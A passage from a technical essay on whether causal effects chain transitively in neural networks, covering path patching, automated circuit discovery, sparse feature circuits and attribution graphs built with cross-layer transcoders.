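| Change A from 0 to 1 with B held fixed: change in Y | −1 | 0 |

The two examples differ only in the last row, which matters for the strict definition of causal irrelevance, under which changing A must never change Y, whatever else we hold fixed. In the first example, A is relevant to Y because changing A changes Y when we hold B fixed. A is also relevant to B, and B to Y, so transitivity holds here even though the total effect of A is zero. In the second example, changing A never changes Y, whether or not we hold B fixed, and B is the only other variable we could hold fixed. A is therefore irrelevant to Y even though A is relevant to B and B is relevant to Y, so transitivity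 fails.

The boulder is a case of the first kind, since it would kill the hiker if he were held upright. The dog bite can be a case of the second kind. In *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive* (2016), Halpern describes the button press with a single variable that is 0 for no press, 1 for a right-hand press and 2 for a left-hand press. The bite changes the variable from 1 to 2, but only a value of 0 would prevent the explosion.

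Beckers and Vennekens model the same story with a separate variable for each hand. If we hold the right hand still in this model, the bomb goes off only if the dog bites, so the bite is now relevant to the explosion under the strict definition.

A similar change affects an example in *Axioms of causal relevance* (Galles and Pearl, 1997), where W = X + 2U, Y = 1 if W is greater than 1, and X and U are each 0 or 1. X changes W by only 1, which is never enough to change Y. Galles and Pearl then replace W with four on/off variables, one for each of its possible values, and present this as a deeper failure of transitivity. The total effect of X on Y is still zero. But when U is 1, W is 2 or 3, and if we hold the "W is 2" variable off, Y turns on only when X is 1, so X is now relevant to Y by their own strict definition.

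Interpretability researchers make this kind of choice when they decide whether to treat a layer as one component or split it into features. A component that is strictly irrelevant in the coarse description can be relevant in the fine one, because the fine description allows more interventions.

### Paths join up, but effects may not

Galles and Pearl compare causal irrelevance with a property of graphs. They say that Z intercepts the paths from X to Y if every directed path from X to Y contains at least one element of Z. Write this as (X ↛ Y | Z)_G, where G is the graph. One of the axioms that govern it is transitivity:

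(X ↛ Y | Z)_G ⟹ (a ↛ Y | Z)_G or (X ↛ a | Z)_G

for every variable a outside X, Y and Z. If Z intercepts every path from X to Y, then it must intercept every path from a to Y or every path from X to a. The reason is easier to see in reverse. If one open path runs from X to a and another runs from a to Y, we can join them to get an open path from X to Y.

A can affect B, and B can affect the output, without A affecting the output. The graph of the second numerical example has arrows from A to B and from B to the output, Y. This path doesn't guarantee that A affects Y, because an arrow means only that *some* change in one variable would change the next, and the changes A can make to B may not include any that change Y. Transitivity is the only graph axiom that Galles and Pearl found to fail for strict irrelevance.

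Transitivity holds if the causal model is stable. An irrelevance is stable if it holds in every model with the same variables and the same inputs to each function, whatever the functions compute. A model is stable if all its irrelevances are. In a stable model, X is irrelevant to Y given Z if and only if Z intercepts every directed path from X to Y, so irrelevance obeys the graph axioms, including transitivity.

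The theorem concerns probabilistic irrelevance, where changing X while Z is fixed doesn't change the probabilities of Y's values. It also extends to strict irrelevance. Strict irrelevance implies probabilistic irrelevance. In a stable model, probabilistic irrelevance implies that Z intercepts every path from X to Y, which in turn implies strict irrelevance.

In both numerical examples, changing one number can make A affect Y. A affects Y if we change the first to Y = B − 2A, and A determines Y if we raise the threshold in the second from 2 to 6. The first null result is a coincidence because it requires the two routes to cancel exactly. The second holds for any threshold below 5, so transitivity can fail even without precisely chosen numbers.

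Stability isn't a useful assumption for a trained transformer. Nearly every component has a path to the output, so the assumption restores transitivity by making almost every component relevant. It also gives no information about how large any effect is.

Bonet added an axiom called weak transitivity, which needs no assumption of stability:

if (X ↛ Y, W | Z) and (W ↛ Y | Z, X), then (X ↛ Y | Z, W)

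The first premise treats Y and W as a pair of outcomes, and requires that changing X changes neither of them when we leave both free to respond. The second requires that changing W doesn't change Y while X is fixed. The conclusion is that X still can't change Y when we hold W fixed. The proof, with Z fixed throughout, goes as follows:

1. Start with X at x and W held at some value w.
2. Move W to the value it would have taken by itself. By the second premise, Y stays the same.
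3. Stop holding W. This changes nothing, because W already has the value it would take anyway.
4. Change X from x to x′. By the first premise, Y stays the same.
5. Hold W at the value it now has, then move it back to w. Again Y stays the same.

The second premise is necessary. Let W copy a background variable U, and let Y turn on only if X is on and W differs from U. Y is always off while W is free, so X has no effect on either variable. But if we hold W at the wrong value, X decides Y. (This model comes from an appendix to Galles and Pearl's paper. It also contradicts one of the rules they list for strict irrelevance, under which the second premise would be redundant. Bonet uses a weaker form of that rule.)

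Weak transitivity extends a null result from one experimental condition to another, such as from a run in which W responds normally to one in which the experimenter freezes W. Despite its name, it doesn't let anyone conclude that A affects the output from the findings that A affects B and B affects the output.

### Halpern's conditions

Halpern looks for conditions under which positive findings do chain. He works with but-for causes on a single fixed background, which for a network means a single prompt. A = a is a but-for cause of B = b if both hold and setting A to some other value would have changed B. Suppose that A = a is a but-for cause of B = b, and B = b is a but-for cause of Y = y. Then A = a is a but-for cause of Y = y if there are values a′, b′ and y′ such that:

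- setting A to a′ gives B = b′;
- setting A to a′ and B to b′ gives Y = y′;
- y′ differs from y.

Halpern proves that these sufficient conditions are also necessary. Setting A to a′ already gives B the value b′, so also setting B to b′ changes nothing. The conditions therefore amount to saying that setting A to a′ changes Y, which is the conclusion we wanted to reach. They explain what a successful chain looks like, but checking them requires the experiment that the chain was supposed to replace.

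A second pair of conditions is more informative. The chain also holds if:

- for every value B can take, some setting of A produces it;
- B lies on every causal path from A to Y.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since a chain can also hold when other routes exist but don't cancel the effect. In each numerical example, the chain fails because at least one condition is not met.

| Condition | B = A, Y = B − A | B = 5 + 3A, Y = 1 if B > 2 |
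|---|---|---|
| Setting A to a new value, and B to the value this produces, changes Y (necessary and sufficient) | Fails | Fails |
| A can produce every value of B | Holds | Fails |
| B lies on every path from A to Y | Fails | Holds |

In the second example, the values B can take include the 0 that the experimenter writes in. If the experimenter had set B only to values that A can produce, they would have found no effect of B on Y, and so no chain from which to wrongly infer that A affects Y.

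Cancellation along a second route also occurs in living things. Halpern credits Richard Scheines with the example of body temperature. Hot weather briefly raises it, which makes the body cool itself back to normal, but it would be odd to say that the hot weather caused the normal temperature. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, use a medical case to show that their own definition of causation isn't transitive. A patient gets his medicine on Monday, which causes Tuesday's doctor not to give him any. That omission causes him to be alive, because a second dose would have killed him. But Monday's treatment doesn't cause him to be alive, because he would have lived without it.

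Halpern suspects that causation seems transitive because everyday causal chains usually are transitive, though he says he bases this mainly on introspection and an informal poll of colleagues. Many such chains have a natural default. If a billiards player doesn't shoot, the first ball stays still, so the second does too. Most components in a neural network have no such default, and even a value of zero isn't a natural default for them.

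### When B is the only route

There is a safe way to reason through an intermediate component when every path from A to the output passes through it. On a fixed prompt, change A from a to a′ and let b′ be the value that B then takes. Then

Y(A = a′) = Y(A = a′, B = b′) = Y(A = a, B = b′) = Y(B = b′)

The first step holds because B already has the value b′. The second holds because A affects Y only through B, and the third because A is at a without intervention. Patching B with b′ therefore reproduces the whole effect of A. In the second numerical example, changing A from 0 to 1 gives b′ = 8. Patching B with 8 leaves Y at 1, which correctly predicts that A has no effect.

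The patch must set B to the value it takes when only A changes. B's value on a counterfactual prompt is usually different, because it also reflects everything else that differs between the prompts. Suppose B = A + C and Y = B, with A and C both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one. Changing only A lowers both B and Y from 2 to 1. Patching B with its counterfactual value lowers Y from 2 to 0, which overstates A's effect because it includes C's.

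If A has other routes to the output, Pearl's identity for total, direct and indirect effects applies, with the change in A taking the place of the change of prompt:

effect of A = [Y(B = b′) − Y] + [Y(A = a′, B = b′) − Y(B = b′)]

where Y alone is the output of the unaltered run. The first bracket is what A does through B. The second is what A does by other routes once B has changed. For Y = B − A, changing A from 1 to 0 gives −1 through B and +1 by the direct route, so the total is 0.

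The auditor needs this measurement to claim that a feature drives the answer through a particular component. It takes only two patched runs in addition to the unaltered one. The first changes the feature and records the component's resulting value, b′, and the new output. The second patches b′ into the component. The first run alone gives the feature's total effect, so there's little reason to infer it from the feature's effect on the component and the component's effect on the output. Path patching extends this method to longer paths.

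Mueller points out that a transformer contains an exact bottleneck, the residual stream after each layer. Immediately after an attention head writes its output at one token position, the stream at that position is enough to serve as the bottleneck, because that output has had no other effect yet. Later heads may copy the information to other positions, and the bottleneck must then include the stream at those positions too. But the stream also contains everything else the model carries forward, so saying that A affects the answer through the residual stream explains very little.

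### Chains of small components

Researchers usually want to chain neurons, heads or features because these are easier to interpret. Mueller sees no reason to expect any of them to be a bottleneck. If one layer of 1,000 neurons separates A from C, there are 1,000 routes between them, each through a different neuron. Two such layers give a million routes. Mueller concludes that we should assume by default that counterfactual dependence is not transitive in neural networks.

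That conclusion doesn't follow. Having many routes violates Halpern's second pair of conditions, but those conditions are only sufficient, so transitivity may still hold. Mueller also thinks the necessary and sufficient conditions are unlikely to hold, because so many neurons influence B that A alone is unlikely to determine its value. But Halpern's conditions apply to a fixed prompt, where everything that doesn't depend on A stays the same. A only has to change B's value, and almost any change to A will do that in a network with continuous activations. The output will then usually change slightly too. If any nonzero effect counts, I expect most chains in a real network to be transitive.

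The more serious difficulty is that A can strongly influence B, and B can strongly influence the output, while A has very little influence on the output. Mueller makes this argument in reply to the objection that his examples are all-or-nothing while networks are continuous, though he accepts that continuous measures make partial causes easier to handle. Researchers also tend to turn continuous effects back into yes-or-no claims by keeping only the components above some threshold.

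A smooth version of the second numerical example illustrates this. B is still 5 + 3A, but Y is now the logistic function of B − 2, which rises gradually from 0 to 1. When A is 0, B is 5 and Y is 0.953. Setting B to 0 lowers Y by 0.83, while changing A to 1 raises Y by only 0.045. A researcher who ignores effects on Y below 0.1 would keep B and discard A, even though that change in A raises B by 3.

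If only effects above a threshold count, A can affect B and B can affect the output Y without A affecting Y, even with no saturation or cancellation. In a linear chain with a single route, the effects multiply. If a unit change in A moves B by 0.3, and a unit change in B moves Y by 0.3, then a unit change in A moves Y by 0.09. With a threshold of 0.1, both links pass but the whole chain fails. A chain can also pass when one of its links fails, since a link of 0.05 followed by one of 10 gives an effect of 0.5.

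Measurements of real networks show that partial cancellation happens, but not that it usually prevents A from affecting the output. For example, the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found offset only part of the effect of the neurons they opposed.

Researchers who require every component in an explanation to affect the final output can miss how the model computes intermediate features, as Mueller's case study shows. Marks and colleagues had used sparse autoencoder features to build a circuit for how Pythia-70M, a very small language model, continues numbered lists. The circuit contained a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that explained how the model computes this feature. Mueller reran the method with the feature's activation as the target instead of the model's answer, and found features in layer 0 that detect particular numbers, features in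 layer 1 that detect sequences of numbers in any order, and features in layer 2 that detect increasing sequences.

The early features were missing from the original circuit, which suggests that their effects on the answer were below its threshold for inclusion. If so, the chain failed at that threshold, but one example from one small model can't show how common such failures are. The new graph also had the drawback of picking up features that respond to numbers inside citations, which were frequent in the data. Including every local link would soon make a graph too large to interpret. Mueller recommends keeping some local links, testing on more varied data, and treating each edge in a circuit as a purely local claim unless B is a bottleneck or A can determine B's value.

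His case against transitivity rests on the structure of networks, and he doesn't estimate how often chains fail. Measuring this for attention heads would take fairly little compute. A single run that patches one head of GPT-2 small and records the output and the activations of all later heads gives the patched head's effect on each of them. With 144 such runs per prompt pair, one for each head, a researcher could find every chain of two heads in which both links exceed a chosen threshold, and count how many of the first heads affect the output by less than that threshold. Measuring how much of each effect passes through the second head would take one more run for each of the 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers.

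## How are effects traced along paths and assembled into circuits?

Measuring how much of one head's effect passes through another requires changing only what the second head receives from the first. In the IOI circuit, for example, S-inhibition head 7.9 can influence the answer by changing the query of name mover 9.9. It can also act through the other name movers, through heads in layer 8, or by writing directly to the logits. Ordinary patching changes 7.9's output for every later component at once, so its result combines the effects of all these routes.

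### One route at a time

A path-specific effect is the part of an effect that travels along a chosen set of connections. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, define it, following Pearl, by editing the model. Let g be the chosen connections, x the reference prompt and x′ the other prompt. Each variable in the graph normally computes a function f of all its inputs. In the edited model it computes

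f_g(inputs in g) = f(inputs in g, all other inputs at their values on x)

The effect of changing x to x′ along g is then

Y_g(x′) − Y(x)

where Y_g is the output of the edited model. If g contains every connection, this is the total effect of the change. If it contains only the routes through one component, it is that component's indirect effect.

Wang and colleagues devised path patching to compute effects of this kind in a transformer. For the route from 7.9 to 9.9's query, it takes four runs:

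1. Run the prompt with three unrelated names and save the output of 7.9.
2. Run the clean prompt and save the output of every head.
3. Run the clean prompt again with 7.9 at its three-name value and all other heads held at their clean values. MLP layers and normalisation steps recompute. Record the query that 9.9 would form at the last token.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, overwriting only 9.9's query with the recorded one. Everything after it recomputes. The fall in the logit difference from run 2 is the result.

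Holding the other heads fixed in run 3 stops the heads in layer 8 from passing on the change in 7.9. In run 4, 7.9 is back at its clean value, so its routes to the logits and to the other name movers don't carry the change. The MLP layers between the two heads do pass it on, because Wang and colleagues count routes through MLPs as direct.

However, changing 9.9's query also lets the heads in layers 10 and 11 respond, including backup name movers that may make up for some of the damage. A small result can therefore mean either that the connection carries little or that later heads compensate for its loss. To exclude these later responses, the experimenter does another run that gives 9.9 its altered output, holds all other heads at their clean values and lets the change reach the logits only directly. Repeating this kind of step traces longer paths, but there are too many to test them all.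 With at most one head per layer, GPT-2 small has 13¹², or about 23 trillion, routes from the embedding to the logits at a single token position.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, one link at a time. They first looked for heads that directly affect the output and found the name movers. Patching routes into the name movers' queries then identified the S-inhibition heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When they patched all four routes at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", as the proposed mechanism predicts. Routes into the S-inhibition heads' values led to the duplicate token and induction heads, and routes into the induction heads' keys led to the previous token heads, 2.2 and 4.11. At every stage they measured the effect on the final logit difference, so each link means that the earlier head affects the output through the later one.

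Patching a head's whole output measures only its net effect, while patching each route separately can reveal the effects that make it up. For example, duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0 each influence the answer through both the values and the keys of the S-inhibition heads, and these two routes have opposite effects.

Path patching doesn't show what information a route carries. To find out, Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads from prompts that changed the repeated name, its position, or both. The resulting logit difference was close to

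2.31 S_pos + 0.99 S_tok

where S_pos is 1 if the position signal is the original one and −1 if it points to the other name. S_tok works the same way for the identity of the name, with 0 for an unrelated name. The heads therefore send two signals over the same connection, and position has more than twice the effect of identity.

### The recanting witness

Outside neural networks, even unlimited experiments can't determine some path-specific effects. Avin and colleagues use the example of AZT, a harsh AIDS drug. In their causal graph, AZT affects survival directly and also causes pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches, and both medicines affect survival. Pneumonia also affects survival directly, but headaches don't.

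Suppose a researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. This requires two values of pneumonia for the same patient, one with AZT for its direct effect on survival and one without AZT for its effect on antibiotic use. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story. A variable R is a recanting witness if an open path leads from the treatment to R, and both an open path and a blocked path lead from R to the outcome. Holding painkillers at their untreated level creates no recanting witness, because headaches affect survival by only one route.

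Their proof uses two models that every possible experiment would find identical. Applied to pneumonia, the models describe two populations, each with three equally common kinds of patient:

| Kind of patient | Population 1, without AZT → with AZT | Population 2, without AZT → with AZT |
|---|---|---|
| First third | pneumonia → none | none → none |
| Second third | none → pneumonia | none → pneumonia |
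| Last third | none → pneumonia | pneumonia → pneumonia |

In both populations, a trial finds pneumonia in one third of untreated patients and two thirds of treated ones. But AZT changes the outcome for every patient in the first population and for only a third of patients in the second. The researcher's question depends on how each patient's outcome with AZT relates to their outcome without it, and no trial observes both.

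According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), a path-specific effect is identifiable in a standard structural model without hidden variables if and only if it has no recanting witness. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) still describes path-specific effects as generally non-identifiable without stronger assumptions. *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (2021) avoids this problem by defining a different quantity, based on changing the information that a path receives.

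A transformer has a recanting witness for every component, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. It is the residual stream that the component reads. The stream feeds the component, but it also continues past it to the later layers. Writing R for the stream and M for the component, the output of a denoising run is

Y(R(x′), M(R(x)))

so M gets the value it computes from the clean stream, while the later layers also receive the counterfactual stream directly. The 2026 paper on recanting twins breaks a treatment's effect into differences between five quantities, and the one that data can't identify has this same form.

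In a network, an ordinary denoising run measures it. Direct access to activations therefore removes the identification problem, because the same network can supply both values of R. Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat the recanting witness as a reason to suspect that patching fails to isolate a component's contribution, which seems to conflate two problems. Their own result shows that denoising computes exactly the path-specific effect with the bypass blocked. This effect differs from the noising effect because the component and the bypass interact, and that interaction would remain even if every quantity were perfectly known.

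When paths interact, there is also no unique way to divide an effect among them. The 2026 paper switches paths one at a time from one treatment value to the other, so that their effects add up to the total. If an AND gate's two inputs arrive by separate paths and both start on, the first path switched gets an effect of 1 and the second gets 0, whichever path the experimenter switches first. In an OR gate, the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. The order makes no difference in a linear model, and Avin and colleagues note that linear models also avoid the identification problem.

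Access also does not make the patched state realistic. Run 3 of path patching produces another hybrid, in which head 7.9 has processed three unrelated names while every other head has processed "Mary" and "John".

### From edges to circuits

Automated methods replace the manual search with a search over the edges of a graph. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) describes the usual graph for GPT-2 small. Its 158 nodes are the 144 heads, the 12 MLP layers, the input and the logits. It has about 32,000 edges, because each component feeds every later one and a head's query, key and value count as separate inputs. Since MLP layers are nodes, the edge from head 7.9 to head 9.9's query excludes the routes through MLPs that path patching includes. The two methods can therefore give the same pair of heads different scores, even on the same prompts.

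To cut an edge from A to B, the experimenter replaces A's contribution to B's input with its counterfactual value. Other components still receive A's current output. The residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so the experimenter can change A's term in B's input alone.

ACDC, the method from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prunes this graph greedily. It cuts an edge, checks whether the output has stayed close enough to the original, and restores the edge if it hasn't. An edge therefore remains in the finished circuit because cutting it changed the output too much when some other edges were already gone. ACDC discards an edge from A to B if cutting it hardly changes the output, even if A strongly affects B.

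Because the search is greedy, its result also depends on the order of the cuts. If two edges feed an OR gate, cutting the first has no effect and cutting the second then turns the output off, so the search keeps whichever edge it tests last. The finished circuit makes that edge look necessary and omits the other. And if the tolerance applies to each cut separately, the small changes from thousands of cuts can add up to a large one.

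Edge attribution patching and its variant EAP-IG estimate each edge's effect from gradients instead of testing edges one by one, then rank the edges and keep the highest-ranked. For an edge into B, they use the gradient of the output score with respect to B's input, so here too an edge means an estimated effect on the output through B, by any route after B. The cut-off discards edges with small estimated effects, including important ones whose effects the gradient underestimates and ones that matter only in combination.

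Khadka's experiments give some idea of how much is lost when edges are discarded before the main search. Khadka ranked the edges with EAP-IG and kept the top 3,000, less than a tenth of the graph. Faithfulness measures how closely the remaining circuit reproduces the full model's predictions, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a circuit with no edges. The top 3,000 edges scored between 0.85 and 1.00 depending on the behaviour, with the lowest scores on completing the documentation of a Python function. For some behaviours, then, a later search among those edges could not be expected to recover everything the ranking had discarded.

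The later search uses a policy trained by reinforcement learning to remove edges, singly or in batches of up to 30. The policy chooses the edges in a batch one at a time and rescores the rest after each choice, so it can learn not to remove two edges that only matter together. On a simple syllogism task that it hadn't seen in training, it kept 1,175 edges with a faithfulness of 0.826. After a short round of further training, it kept 290 edges and faithfulness rose to 0.920. The model and task hadn't changed, so the first circuit's size mostly reflected the search. Khadka concedes that the policy does worse than a separate search for each behaviour on both circuit size and compute.

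Every edge in a circuit can affect the output even if some of the paths those edges form do not. Suppose component B sends out two numbers, one copied from A and one from G. Component C copies only the number from G, and D copies only the number from A. The output is C + D, and A and G are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one. Cutting A→B lowers the output from 2 to 1, and so does cutting B→C. A circuit will therefore contain both edges, and a reader will probably see a path from A through B to C. But patching that path changes nothing, because A affects the output only through the edge from B to D.

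An attention head can carry more than one signal at once because its output is a vector, and the S-inhibition heads demonstrably send two. Mueller recommends treating all the components along a patched path as a single mediator, so effects measured on two separate paths can't simply be joined where the paths meet.

### Features that appear from nowhere

Splitting components into features should help, because a feature that tracks one thing is less likely to mix two signals. In 2024, Marks and colleagues introduced sparse feature circuits, which are found by applying the same kind of search to features from sparse autoencoders. Ablation is also easier to interpret with these features, because they are off by default and setting one to zero puts it in a state it is often in anyway.

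Mueller notes that every edge in these circuits represents an influence on the output. The cut-off therefore removes features that affect an intermediate feature but have little measurable effect on the answer. This seems to have happened in the numbered-list circuit from the previous section. Marks and colleagues found that Pythia-70M continues such lists by combining two mechanisms, one that promotes the next item in an ordered sequence and one that copies earlier parts of the list. In the circuit, the first mechanism starts at the layer 3 succession feature, which has no incoming edges, so the circuit doesn't show what activates that feature.

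When Mueller retargeted the search at that feature, the new graph contained the number and sequence detectors already described and a second chain based on punctuation. Features in layer 0 respond to all commas, features in layer 1 only to commas in lists of numbers, and features in layer 2 to both the commas and the items in such lists. The number features also feed features that copy patterns in particular contexts, and these copying features contribute to the more general succession features.

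Mueller takes this as stronger evidence that the layer 3 feature represents succession, though mainly of numbers. The claim about succession is convincing, since a feature built from detectors of increasing sequences is unlikely to represent something else. The restriction to numbers is harder to judge from the graph, because the prompts were numbered lists. A search on those prompts would find number detectors even if the feature responded equally well to days of the week.

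An edge in the new graph represents an effect on the succession feature, while an edge in the old graph represents an effect on the answer. Joining the graphs end to end suggests a path from digits to the next list number, but this relies on the kind of chaining that fails in the boulder and hiker example. The two patched runs described in the previous section would show whether the sequence detectors influence the answer through the succession feature.

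### How many local links to keep

Whether the extra features belong in the circuit depends on its purpose. Mueller suggests that editing or pruning a model may require only the components that change its output. Predicting how the model will behave on new kinds of input requires at least some of the local links, because they show what an intermediate feature responds to. For example, the original circuit gives no way to guess whether Pythia would continue a list separated by semicolons, but the comma detectors at least suggest that the separator could matter.

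Local links multiply quickly, however. If a circuit has 20 features and a separate search finds 20 inputs for each, the graph can grow to 420 features, and those inputs have inputs of their own. Some of these inputs will also be accidents of the data, like the citation detectors in Mueller's graph. Mueller treats the choice of what to include as a trade-off between finding everything that helps to explain the behaviour and keeping the description short. On this view, the number-list detectors deserve priority over the citation detectors because they explain more of what the succession feature does, though a low bar for inclusion would admit both.

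A single threshold on a single score can't settle this, because an edge has at least two relevant sizes: how much A changes B, and how much of that change reaches the output. In the smooth example from the previous section, where B = 5 + 3A and the output levels off, these are 3 and 0.045. If a circuit includes both numbers, an engineer who wants to edit the model can ignore the edge, while a researcher studying how B arises can keep it. It would also make sense to search for inputs only to features that have a large effect on the output, as Mueller did for one feature, and to repeat the search on different prompts before keeping the results.

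## Do attribution graphs support explanations with several steps?

Circuit searches usually score an edge from A to B by its effect on the final output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) instead builds attribution graphs, which describe how a model reached one answer to one prompt. In these graphs, an edge from A to B records how much A contributes to B itself. This keeps the local links that Mueller had to recover with a second search, but it also makes every explanation a chain of local claims, and such chains can fail, as the example of the boulder and the hiker showed.

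Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic deal with this by building a simplified stand-in for the model in which effects multiply along a path and add up across paths, so chaining is valid there. Whether it is valid in the model depends on how similarly the two respond to changes.

### Building the stand-in

MLP layers are the main obstacle to tracing a feature's influence through a network, because their neurons respond nonlinearly. A transcoder is a second network that learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, using only a few active features at a time. It approximates the computation between two points in the network, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations at one point. Researchers can therefore use transcoders to follow a feature's influence past the MLP layer.

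Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of the MLP there and in every later layer:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ is the list of feature activations, and ŷ^ℓ is the estimate of the MLP layer's output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. Training penalises the squared error of the estimate and the number of active features. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

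Swapping the transcoder in for all the MLP layers gives a replacement model. In the 18-layer case, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a test set, which included only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence. Small errors grow as they pass through the layers. To remove them, Ameisen and colleagues make two further changes for each prompt they study:

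1. They freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators at the values these have in the original model on that prompt. Each head then moves a fixed share of information from one position to another, which is a linear operation.
2. They add back whatever the transcoder missed in each MLP output, as a constant. In the graph these constants appear as error nodes, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones.

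The resulting local replacement model has exactly the same activations and logits as the original. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models compute the answer the same way.

The graph's nodes are the active features, the prompt's token embeddings, the error nodes and the most likely output tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t is

edge(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

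where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the change in the target's input per unit of the source. The weight adds up every linear route between the two, through the residual stream and the frozen heads. Apart from constant terms, a feature's incoming edges add up to its input before the threshold. For example, a source with activation 4 and weight 0.5 contributes +2, one with activation 3 and weight −1 contributes −3, and an error node might contribute +1.5. The total is 0.5. Without the error node it would be −1, so the unexplained part can decide whether a feature is active.

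### Multiplying along paths and adding across them

The stand-in is linear, so as long as no feature crosses its threshold, the interaction effect is zero and gates like those in earlier sections can't arise. A path's effect is the product of the weights w along it, and the total effect is the sum of the effects of all paths.

Let W be a matrix of these weights, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The entries of W² add up all the two-step routes between each pair of nodes, those of W³ add up the three-step routes, and so on. Every edge leads to a later layer, so the powers eventually become zero, and

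W + W² + W³ + … = (I − W)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. To see why, multiply I + W + W² + … by I − W. Everything cancels except I. The right-hand side gives the total effect of every node on every other in one calculation.

Ameisen and colleagues measure indirect influence with this formula, which they write as (I − A)⁻¹ − I, but they put different numbers into the matrix. They replace each edge with its absolute value, then divide the edges entering each node by their sum. The difference matters in the earlier cancellation example, where B = A and Y = B − A.

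| | Signed weights | Normalised absolute weights |
|---|---|---|
| A→B | +1 | 1 |
| B→Y | +1 | ½ |
| A→Y | −1 | ½ |
| Effect of A through B | +1 | ½ |
| Direct effect of A | −1 | ½ |
| Total for A on Y | 0 | 1 |

Changing A doesn't change Y, yet A gets the highest possible influence score, 1. The paper's pseudocode for pruning uses absolute values. The paper also mentions setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, but this gives A the same score here.

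A node's influence score is easier to interpret as the probability that a random walk visits it. The walk starts at Y and repeatedly steps back along an incoming edge, which is chosen with probability equal to its normalised weight. Every walk in this graph must end at A, so A's score is 1. It would still be 1 if the direct edge were −0.9 or +5, although the true total effect would then be 0.1 or 6.

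Pruning by influence is a reasonable way to decide what to keep, because it retains A and its negative edge, whereas ordinary noising would find no effect of A and might discard it. But a high influence score doesn't show that changing the node would change the answer. To estimate that, a reader needs the signed weights. Even these may be misleading after pruning, because the default setting keeps only the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output. If two large routes nearly cancel, the discarded 20% can determine the sign of the total.

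### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The best-known graph comes from the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have memorised this as a single association, or it could first identify Texas and then its capital.

The graph supports the two-step account. Features for Dallas feed features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" feed features that promote naming a capital city. The Texas and capital features together promote "Austin". A weaker path also runs from Dallas to "Austin" without going through the Texas features.

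Lindsey and colleagues tested this by changing groups of features in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and those for saying "Austin", but had little effect on the features for saying a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

The swap is good evidence that the model represents the state internally and uses it to choose the capital, since a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would give no reason to expect Sacramento. However, it tests only the second half of the chain, from state to capital, because the experimenters set the state features directly. Suppressing the Dallas features tests the whole effect of "Dallas" on "Austin", but does not show how much of it passes through the Texas features and how much takes the shortcut.

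### How complete are the graphs?

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph the error nodes account for. The completeness score is the share of nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens. It is stricter because a route doesn't count if it leads back to an error node at any step.

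For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer instead of a cross-layer one, completeness was almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score fell to 0.37. These scores are for example graphs, not averages. Gaps in the explanation compound over multiple steps. If 80% of the input is explained at every step, a backward trace stays free of error nodes 64% of the time over two steps and 33% over five.

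Pruning makes the graphs less complete. On an acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, compared with 0.70 for the 55 nodes left by the default setting and 0.58 for a graph with 27 nodes. The diagrams in the papers are even smaller, because researchers choose the parts they find most interesting and group similar features by hand. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour those final diagrams explain.

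The number of steps also depends on the transcoder. On an analogy between capital cities and countries, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with one transcoder per layer. The per-layer graph included a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it omits an interaction that the per-layer graph showed, in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other over several layers. A graph with three steps is therefore not enough to conclude that the model takes three steps to reach an answer.

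### Do interventions agree with the graph?

Some of the apparent confirmation is automatic. Suppose a graph has a path from A to B to C to the answer, and an experimenter suppresses A with attention frozen. The fall in B follows almost directly from how the edge from A to B was calculated. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that only the later effects, on C and on the answer, test the graph.

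One experiment ablated every active feature on 20 prompts and measured the change in all later features. The rank correlation between the graph's influence scores and the measured effects was 0.72. Few pairs of features had a high influence score but no measured effect, which suggests that near-complete cancellation is uncommon between individual features. Influence scores have no sign, so the comparison used only the size of each effect. The experiment also froze the original model's attention patterns, so it couldn't detect effects that depend on changes in where a head attends.

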